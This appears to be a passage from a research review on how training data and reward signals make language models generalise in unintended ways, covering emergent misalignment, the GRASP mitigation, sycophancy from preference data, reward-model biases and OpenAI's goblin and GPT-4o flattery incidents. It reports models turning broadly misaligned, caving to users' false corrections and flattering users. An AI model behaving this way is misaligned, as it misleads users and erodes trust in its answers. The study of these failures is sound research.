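$$|u_1 \cdot u_S|\,|v_1 \cdot v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\lVert\mu\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r}}$$

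A value of 1 means perfect recovery. The bound is 0.9 if the shared property pushes five times as hard as the task and the task has 16 directions. It drops to 0, which guarantees nothing, if both push equally hard and the task has four directions.

The theorem therefore assumes that the unwanted property dominates the training signal. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that spurious links are surprising to a pretrained model. The model already assigns a high probability to code working, for instance, but not to every program coming from someone hiding a flaw, so learning the latter takes larger updates. The argument is plausible for insecure code but less obviously so for milder properties. In the Reddit model, the strongest component accounted for 63.4% of the variance in the weight changes on average, which confirms that one direction dominated. That direction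 may not represent politics, however, because most Reddit posts also use informal language.

The weights don't show whether the developer wanted the property. If a company trains an assistant to answer in a warm tone, warmth may be the strongest part of the change in the weights. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues accept that someone has to inspect the direction and decide whether to remove it.

### GRASP

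To stop a model from learning the unwanted property, they propose GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns). The developer first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and records $u_1$ and $v_1$ for every adapted matrix. The developer then discards the additions and trains again from the start. At each step of the second run, GRASP removes from the gradient $g$, the proposed change to a matrix, whatever lies along the recorded direction:

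$$g \;\leftarrow\; g - \langle g,\, u_1 v_1^{\top}\rangle\, u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

The angle brackets measure how much of $g$ points in that direction. Earlier methods delete a direction from the model's internal activity, which also deletes anything useful that pretraining stored there. GRASP keeps the pretrained knowledge and only prevents the model from adding to it along that direction.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on insecure code, on a set of 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong medical advice, and on the Reddit data:

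| Training data | Broad effect: ordinary training | Broad effect: GRASP | Task score: ordinary training | Task score: GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Right-leaning finance posts | +0.137 rightward | +0.061 | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

The task scores measure how often the model writes vulnerable code, how closely it follows the medical dataset's instructions to mislead, and how much financial substance its answers contain. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. In the insecure-code experiment, GRASP still reduced misalignment from 59.1% to 0.0% when incoherent answers were included.

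These results are causal evidence in a limited sense. Each experiment used the same base model and data throughout, so blocking the direction probably caused most of the reduction. The choice of direction also mattered. One direction came from comparing answers that a judge had labelled aligned or misaligned. Blocking it left 0.6% of answers misaligned after one pass through the insecure code, but 3.3% after two. Blocking GRASP's direction kept the rate at zero after two and three passes.

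The intervention doesn't establish that the dataset's slant caused the drift. By construction, GRASP blocks the largest change that ordinary fine-tuning makes, so it might reduce many side effects of training, whatever their source. The Reddit results fit this explanation quite well. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.69 for financial substance, so fine-tuning had made its advice worse, and GRASP's 0.99 recovers only part of the loss. On both measures, the GRASP model scored between the original model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one, as would a model that had simply learned less from the data. The insecure-code result is harder to explain this way, because the model still learned the task almost completely. Training on a politically balanced set of posts, or blocking a random direction of the same kind, would test the causal claim more directly.

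### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

A model could fit the billing data by learning to apologise only about bills. The usual explanation for why it doesn't is that pretraining has already taught it many kinds of speaker, and shifting towards one of them takes less change than building a new exception. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write their persona account as a mixture over personas $p$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

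By itself, the equation allows a model to make the dataset's persona more likely only on prompts about code, rather than on every prompt $x$. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, provides direct evidence about which solution training favours. According to the summary in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss on narrow data than a narrowly misaligned one.

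A toy model shows that some spread is likely even without personas. Let the log-odds of an apology be $b + c$ on billing requests and $b$ on all others. Before training, $b$ is −4 and $c$ is 0, so the model apologises about 2% of the time. Every training record is about a bill, so each step raises $b$ and $c$ equally, and there are no records of other requests to keep $b$ low. By the time the log-odds on billing requests reach +4, or 98%, $b$ has risen to 0 and the model apologises in half of its responses to other requests, such as those for pasta recipes.

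The split depends on the number and size of the features. If billing requests had three cues of equal size, $b$ would rise only to −2 and the rate for recipes would be about 12%. If there were instead one billing cue and the general feature were twice as large, the general feature would account for four fifths of the change and the rate would be about 92%. A persona that the model represents strongly after pretraining might behave like this larger feature.

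Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested a related idea on real models. They suppose that an assistant has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and that the effects of training spread widely when training changes this persona. They trained models to show four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and praising the user, under 15 different system messages. For each of the 120 resulting models, they measured narrowness, which is how much more often the behaviour occurred under the training message than under other messages.

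Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behaviour learned under more unusual messages often appeared only with those messages. Before training, the researchers had measured how far each message moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The correlation between this distance and how narrowly the behaviour was confined was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

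They also changed the distance directly, using a system message that gave the model a playful persona. Training the model to respond under that message as it would by default reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught it to praise users under the same message, narrowness was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the earlier training. For goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Training the playful persona to imitate other personas also reduced narrowness in these cases, though usually by less, so closeness to the default is probably not the whole explanation.

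Instruction datasets normally train the default assistant, so on this account their incidental properties are especially likely to spread. The account does not predict which properties will spread from which subjects.

### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

In preference training, properties that both responses share roughly cancel out, but a consistent difference between the models that wrote the responses does not. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that such a difference can change behaviour that hardly appears in the data.

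One study measured sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B, an open assistant with published training data. After the model correctly answers a factual multiple-choice question, the user objects, for example by claiming to have checked the textbook. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model then switches to a wrong answer, over 1,000 questions and 11 objections. In about half of the model's direct preference optimization (DPO) data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. On the same test, the larger Qwen model's sycophancy rate was 22.5 times that of the smaller one.

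| OLMo-3-7B after | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 12% |
| DPO on the full preference data | 32% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs only | 35% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

The reversed labels are a strong control. The prompts and responses were identical, so neither the subject matter nor additional training can explain the difference between 35% and 0.6%.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 student models on data from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six other preference-training methods raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO, while instruction tuning on only the chosen responses raised it less than half as much as DPO did.

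The mathematics of DPO suggests why the contrast matters. If model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one, the scores that best explain the labels are $\log\left(p_C(y \mid x)/p_R(y \mid x)\right)$. By the DPO formula, the ideal student is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The student becomes more likely to write whatever $C$ writes more often than $R$. But this holds only for prompts like those in the data, and very few prompts in the data resemble the test. Only 4% of the records have more than one turn. In 11 of these the user corrects a fact, and none shows the model giving in to a false correction. The student must have generalised from other differences between the two Qwen models.

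A general preference for agreement doesn't explain the result either. A judge found agreement with the user in 5.93% of chosen responses and 6.41% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time, so at face value, training on the data should make the model resist false claims.

The researchers also could not trace the sycophancy to a small set of records. Removing the 60,000 that seemed most responsible did not reduce it, and a random sample of about 75,000 was enough to produce the full effect. An audit of individual records would probably miss a signal spread across so many records.

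Whether sycophancy itself transferred is less certain. Within a model family, larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so the ratio of sycophancy rates also tracks other differences. Several of the objections are commands, such as to correct the answer immediately. A student that had learned to follow the user's latest message more closely could change its answer without having learned to please the user. The test covers only factual multiple-choice questions, and all the students had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

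The result also differs from subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's preferences from data that doesn't visibly express them. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* notes that this transfer fails when the two models have different initial weights. OLMo and Qwen are separate model families, so the result probably has a different mechanism.

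### How contrived the datasets are

One objection is that most of these datasets were built to produce the effect. Graham and colleagues note that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2026) argues that narrow training is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommends mixing in ordinary data. When they mixed their economics data with an equal amount of general assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original on all ten subjects, while the right-leaning model differed on only two.

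The toy model predicts this dilution. A recipe without an apology pushes $b$ down, so more of the change has to go into $c$. In a large mixture, thousands of such examples would counteract a batch of a few hundred records, which is a good reason not to apply the rates from these experiments to full post-training. But companies do fine-tune finished assistants on their own small datasets, and the experiments represent that practice much better.

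The sycophancy study is the hardest to dismiss as contrived, because OLMo 3's developers built the preference data to improve an assistant and sycophancy rose during ordinary training. The design of the data still matters. In Tülu 3, whose preference data came from many models and a judge, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues used the two Qwen models to rewrite the responses to the same prompts, sycophancy more than doubled.

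### Whether this is shortcut learning

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as shortcut learning. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition fairly well. The training data are consistent with both "write insecure code when asked for code" and "be malicious", just as the pictures of stars and moons were consistent with classifying by either shape or position. The model partly learns the unintended rule, and the mistake shows only on inputs unlike the training data.

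But this only partly resembles dataset bias in supervised learning. A classifier that relies on word overlap instead of the intended rule fails at its task when the overlap is misleading. The insecure-code model does its trained task correctly but also shows unwanted behaviour. Blocking the unwanted direction barely reduced its ability to write vulnerable code, whereas a classifier without its only cue would have to guess. Similarly, nearly all of Graham and colleagues' models kept their accuracy on school maths problems to within one percentage point.

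The statistical structure also differs from that of a shortcut in the older sense, which begins with a feature that predicts a label within the dataset. Insecure code and malice, like the apologies, do not vary within their dataset. The model links insecure code to malice because it learned in pretraining what sort of person hides a security flaw. A network that had not been trained on text about such people could learn the same code without giving hostile answers about history or cooking. A network needs no such background to learn the shortcut in the stars and moons example.

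For these reasons, unintended generalisation is the better term for emergent misalignment and the political shifts. The sycophancy result is closer to a shortcut, because knowing which model wrote a response is enough to predict the label in every pair. Even there, the behaviour that spread almost never appeared in the responses themselves.

A shortcut within one task and a habit that spreads to other tasks call for different training data. To correct a shortcut, the developer needs examples of the same task in which the cue fails, such as pairs of sentences that share words but don't imply each other. More billing replies, with and without apologies, would teach the model when to apologise about bills, but it might still apologise in recipes. The training data also need to include recipes to limit the spread.

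## Biases observed in reward models and released assistants

OLMo 3's preference data did not favour agreement with the user, yet training on it made the model more sycophantic. For other biases, researchers have found a small skew in the preference data and a much more consistent one in the scores of reward models trained on it. The oldest example is the bias towards longer responses. Released assistants have shown similar biases, but most of the evidence about the causes comes from the companies that built them.

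### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three open preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to questions, and Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes. In RLCD, a model wrote both responses in each pair, under prompts designed to make one better. The researchers counted how often the longer response was chosen. They also trained a reward model on each dataset, had it score eight responses to the same prompt, and measured the correlation between length and score.

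A percentage and a correlation are hard to compare directly. If length and score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the longer of two responses gets the higher score with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which gives the last column below:

| Dataset | Longer response is the chosen one | Correlation of length with score | Longer response would score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
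| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 76% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 69% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 73% |

The reward models favour longer responses more consistently than the labels do, but this doesn't prove that they overestimate the importance of length. A model that had learned only WebGPT's 56% skew towards longer responses would score every longer response slightly higher, so its scores would correlate almost perfectly with length. A high correlation can therefore mean that the model learned little besides the length skew. The WebGPT reward model ranked only 61.5% of test pairs correctly, which fits this explanation.

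The distinction matters less once developers use the scores to train an assistant. If scores mostly follow length, the assistant can raise them most easily by writing more, however little each extra word adds.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confidently the reward models ranked each training pair, and found that confidence stayed near zero on most pairs. When the models were confident, they usually ranked the longer response higher, and they did so in most of their confident mistakes too. The analysis of DPO with a noisy core feature would predict something similar, since length is easier to measure than quality. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, likewise treat such a bias as a property of the training data and the learning process together.

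The researchers removed the skew by discarding pairs until the longer and shorter responses were equally likely to be chosen, and the effect differed across the three datasets. On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, so the model could learn something besides length. On WebGPT, the correlation fell to −0.13, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though length no longer predicted the label. That reward model may have learned other features that go with length in newly generated responses, such as the amount of detail.

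### Whether the extra length was an improvement

Singhal and colleagues then trained assistants with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. To separate length from everything else, they sorted responses into groups of similar length and compared scores before and after training within each group. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. As a further check, they sampled eight responses from the starting assistant and kept the longest. Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared the results with the starting assistant's ordinary responses:

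| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the score gain that remains at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

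On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in score came from longer responses, and only 2% came from other changes. The 2% is imprecise because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together, 15.1% of the increase came from other changes.

Training on length alone produced about the same win rate as training on the learned reward, so the reward models' other preferences added little that the judges valued. But the judges weren't simply choosing longer responses. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the assistant trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%, so training for length evidently changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding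 and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

### Five features tested separately

Length often comes with other features, so a correlation between length and reward can't show which feature a reward model responds to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

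For each feature, they took 100 queries and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any side effect of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

Four reward models, all trained on the open Skywork preference collection, disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of the pairs. Random guessing would disagree half the time, so the models predicted people's choices only moderately better than chance. For jargon and vagueness, the disagreement rate exceeded 50%.

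A strong model preference doesn't always conflict with human preferences. The models favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, so the conflict rate for structure was only about 13%. With sycophancy, the models and people chose the flattering version at fairly similar rates but often in different pairs, so the conflict rate was about 41%. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since three votes are a noisy measure when two answers differ mainly in style.

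The pairs were also imperfectly matched. In the paper's sample pair for length, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a point about stress hormones. Someone who prefers that answer may want the added information rather than the extra words.

On average across the features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. This understates the difference, because people slightly disliked the features on average, while the models favoured them.

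The same study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. They chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people did so in about 50%. Developers who use such models to label preference data could therefore add a skew towards flattery that human annotators would not.

### Tracing the features to training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a source of these biases in 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. They suggest that reward models can amplify small imbalances like these into much stronger preferences.

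Imbalances in the training data plausibly contributed to the reward models' biases, but the size of each imbalance doesn't match well with how often the models disagreed with people. Lists had the larger imbalance but the least disagreement. Jargon was close to balanced, yet the models disagreed with the majority of people about it more than half the time. The reward models started from pretrained Gemma and Llama models, which may already have associated technical language with expertise. Retraining on data without the imbalance would show how much of the preference came from the Skywork data.

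Instead, the researchers added new pairs that penalise each feature. They selected pairs in which neither response had the feature, added it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. After further training on these pairs, the average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The gains were uneven:

| Feature | Change in conflict with the human majority (points) |
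|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

On structure, people liked the lists, so teaching the model to penalise lists moved it away from human preferences. On sycophancy, the models already favoured flattery slightly less often than people did before the new training. The experiment shows that new data can change the models' preferences, but not that the original data created them.

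### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human labels favor responses that agree with the user. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

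All else equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The data also favoured truthful responses, a preference that conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

Researchers wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions and used the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant, to score responses to them. Sycophantic responses scored higher than brief corrections 95% of the time. They usually scored lower than corrections that also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions they still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers were also less reliable on the harder misconceptions.

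The 95% probably overstates the effect of agreement itself. The researchers chose each sycophantic response because it scored highest of 4,096 samples on a related reward model, so it also had any other features that such a model rewards. People wrote the brief corrections, which were not selected this way.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When it picked the best of up to 32 ordinary responses, two of the three measured kinds decreased. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two kinds increased, including the tendency to give more positive feedback on work the user liked. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so that stage can't be the only cause.

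Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separate sycophancy from appropriate agreement. A language model judged whether each claim by a user was valid and how strongly each response endorsed it. The last two columns below show, for two kinds of claim, how much more often the chosen response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one (in percentage points):

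| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response was chosen in about 59% of pairs in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, a skew about as small as the one for length. In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the skew is much weaker for users' invalid moral claims than for their valid factual ones, which suggests that annotators often had good reason to prefer agreement. Chatbot Arena fits this explanation poorly, because its voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid.

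If users in a dataset are usually right, a reward model can learn to reward agreement with the user instead of accuracy, even when the agreement in the data is appropriate.

### Biases in newer reward models

Developers now curate preference data partly to remove such biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, mostly on questions with known answers.

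Fein and colleagues tested for length bias by comparing wrong answers to school maths problems with concise and verbose versions of the right answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise right ones 171 and the verbose right ones 477. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, was much more likely to favour the right answer when it was verbose. Several newer ones had the opposite bias. Scoring a verbose right answer below a concise one may be reasonable, but these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' bias to training data curated to counter a preference for long responses.

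The reward models also penalised answers that expressed doubt. When a right answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Among wrong answers, the models favoured confident ones. The bias may come from annotators, since Movva and colleagues found that responses expressing uncertainty did worse in HH-RLHF, but Fein and colleagues did not trace it to particular data.

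For sycophancy, they used only questions that a reward model answered correctly without help, then added a suggestion from the user. The table shows how often the model gave its highest score to the suggested answer:

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
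| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

All five models sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one that the user suggested. But DeBERTa also switched away from 40% of its right answers when the user suggested the same answer, which can't be sycophancy. The longer prompt probably caused these errors. The evidence of sycophancy is clearer for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which almost never switched away from a right answer when the user suggested it, but did so more than half the time when the user suggested a wrong one.

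The scores also correlated with how closely a response resembled a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Training on pairs from different models could produce this bias, although a model's style may also correlate with better answers.

Fein and colleagues could partly correct the simpler biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over examples with a feature and over examples without it, and took the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activity $h$ before the model computed its score:

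$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This reduced the biases about length and uncertainty, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within one percentage point of the original 70.1%. It didn't work for sycophancy, because making a model resist incorrect suggestions also made it less likely to accept correct ones or caused other losses. Fein and colleagues suspect that removing one direction may redirect such a bias instead of eliminating it.

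### ChatGPT's goblins

Outsiders can test open reward models, but they can't see the rewards used to train commercial assistants. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of how one of those rewards went wrong.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was too familiar. OpenAI looked for verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but did not find this alarming. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in one optional personality, "Nerdy", whose system message asked for a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, the number of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it.

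OpenAI then compared responses to the same tasks with and without creature words during reinforcement learning. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The reward applied only when the Nerdy message was present, but as training went on, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the message.

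Goblin mentions can increase by the same proportion with and without the message and still be far more common with it. If they tripled from 1% to 3% with the message and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it, they would still be 100 times as likely with the message.

The bias could also spread through reuse of the model's own outputs. According to OpenAI, some responses generated during reinforcement learning later became examples for instruction tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with unusual numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

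OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

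### GPT-4o's flattery

An earlier episode had more serious effects. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It notes that user ratings can favour agreeable responses and calls its explanation an early assessment.

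Reward signals that look harmless separately can together favor flattery. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering reply 1 point less than a frank one, and each of three new signals gives the flattering reply 0.4 points more. The frank reply still scores higher with one or two of the new signals, but with all three, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher.

OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. User approval was weak evidence of safety because it was part of what the new reward encouraged.

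### What a developer's post-mortem can establish

OpenAI could compare responses during training and search its tuning data, which outsiders could not do. Its account of the goblin habit is most convincing on where the habit occurred, because OpenAI counted the mentions directly and found them concentrated in the Nerdy personality. The reward comparison is also fairly strong evidence because it used responses to the same tasks. But goblins appear in playful prose, so the reward may have favoured playfulness in general.

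The explanation for the spread is less well supported. Something else in the same training run could have raised mentions both with and without the Nerdy message. A second run without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI reports no such run. OpenAI also filtered the data and removed the reward together, which makes it harder to tell which fix worked. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update supports the view that the update caused the flattery, but doesn't identify which change in it was responsible.

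Nobody outside OpenAI can check the figures, and the company decides what to publish. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) notes that Wired had reported the Codex instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The explanation may be right, but these are reasons to treat it as a well-informed hypothesis until someone tests it independently.

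### Flawed rewards and fixed datasets

A flawed reward can come from a correlation in a dataset, as when a reward model learns from preference pairs to reward length. It can also be badly specified from the start, with no misleading correlation learned from examples. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes such a case, in which an agent in a computer game pursued its reward at the expense of other measures of success.

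Written grading instructions can have a similar flaw. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a model judge favour sycophancy. They then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. Instructions that emphasised these values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. OpenAI doesn't explain how it produced the Nerdy scores, so the goblin reward could have come from either source.

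The two problems also develop differently during training. Instruction tuning on a fixed dataset has a natural stopping point. If 5% of the responses mention goblins, the loss is lowest when the model mentions them in about 5% of its responses to similar prompts. A reward has no such target. For the best trade-off between score and drift, the formula behind DPO gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

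If every response with a goblin gets a bonus $b$ and scores are otherwise unrelated to goblins, the odds of a goblin rise by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. With $b = 2\beta$, the factor is about 7.4, so a rate of 0.1% becomes 0.7%. If the next model starts from this one and is trained with the same bonus, the rate rises to 5%, and a third round raises it to 29%. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but a small bonus can compound in this way.

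Developers can search a fixed dataset before training. But many high-reward responses don't exist until the model generates them, so an audit also has to cover outputs during training. Once developers reuse those outputs for instruction tuning, the reward's flaw becomes an ordinary correlation in a dataset. Removing the reward would then not be enough, because the next model could still learn to mention goblins from its predecessor's responses.

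## Interventions on data and training

OpenAI removed the goblin reward and filtered its training data at the same time, so nobody can tell which change helped. Making one change at a time gives better evidence about a cause. If giving some training pairs more weight weakens a bias, the bias can be controlled through the data, even if it began in pretraining. Researchers tried most such remedies on labelled datasets first, and several now have counterparts for preference or instruction data.

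### Balancing and filtering

Builders balance a dataset by adding or removing examples until an incidental feature no longer predicts the label. Liu and colleagues did this for SNLI with a list of suspect phrases. Adversarial filtering doesn't need a list. The builders train a classifier on part of the data, run it on the rest and discard the examples it classifies easily, often repeating this with a different split. They assume that an easy example probably contains an incidental feature that predicts the label.

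SWAG, a dataset in which a model chooses the likely next event in a scene, used this method in 2018, and several later datasets adopted it. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* describes what followed as an arms race. Within a year or two of the first results, larger models raised scores from 59% to 86% on SWAG, from 47% to 93% on HellaSWAG and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande, and builders responded with more aggressive filters. The paper takes this to mean that stronger models exploit ever smaller correlations. The scores alone don't establish that, since models that had become better at the task would also score higher.

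The paper's main argument, which doesn't depend on those scores, is that balancing a dataset can either leave cues behind or remove what the model should learn. Data balanced for single words can still contain two-word phrases that predict the label. The exclusive-or function shows how balancing can remove too much. It outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Across its four possible examples, neither input alone predicts the output, so the data are already balanced for single features. To balance pairs of inputs as well, a builder would have to add every example again with the wrong output. Each pair would then appear equally often with 0 and 1, and no model could learn the function. By the same reasoning, a text dataset balanced for every combination of words, up to the length of its longest document, contains nothing to learn.

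That extreme case doesn't rule out moderate balancing. According to the paper, balancing can remove some correlations, but it is an open question whether any amount would remove all the spurious ones and keep the signal. The paper also argues that such a balance may not be desirable, because some correlations are knowledge that readers rely on when context is missing, for example that people are usually happy to receive a gift. A model trained on data without this link couldn't make a sensible guess in such cases.

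Balancing length in preference data raises the same difficulty. If longer answers are often more complete, a reward model trained on data in which the longer response wins exactly half the time may learn to undervalue completeness. When Singhal and colleagues balanced length in the WebGPT data, accuracy fell almost to chance, but the result doesn't show whether the lost accuracy came from length itself or from qualities correlated with it.

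### Reweighting preference pairs

Patterning keeps nearly every pair and changes how much weight each one gets in training. Wang and colleagues applied it to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on Skywork's preference data. They measured bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that gives each question a better and a worse answer, each written in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting. Pairing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the same style in the normal ones, and the less elaborate style in the hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three kinds.

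To choose the weights, the researchers sampled many versions of the trained reward model with slightly different parameters. For each training pair, they checked whether the versions with a lower loss on that pair also tended to have a lower loss on each split of RM-Bench. Write $\phi_i$ for the loss on split $i$, $\ell_j$ for the loss on training pair $j$ and $L$ for the average training loss. The susceptibility of split $i$ to pair $j$ is

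$$\chi_{ij} = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\right]$$

A negative value means that giving pair $j$ more weight should lower the loss on split $i$. The researchers then set a target $t$, which asked for a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower one on normal and hard comparisons. The new weight of each pair is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+} t)_j$$

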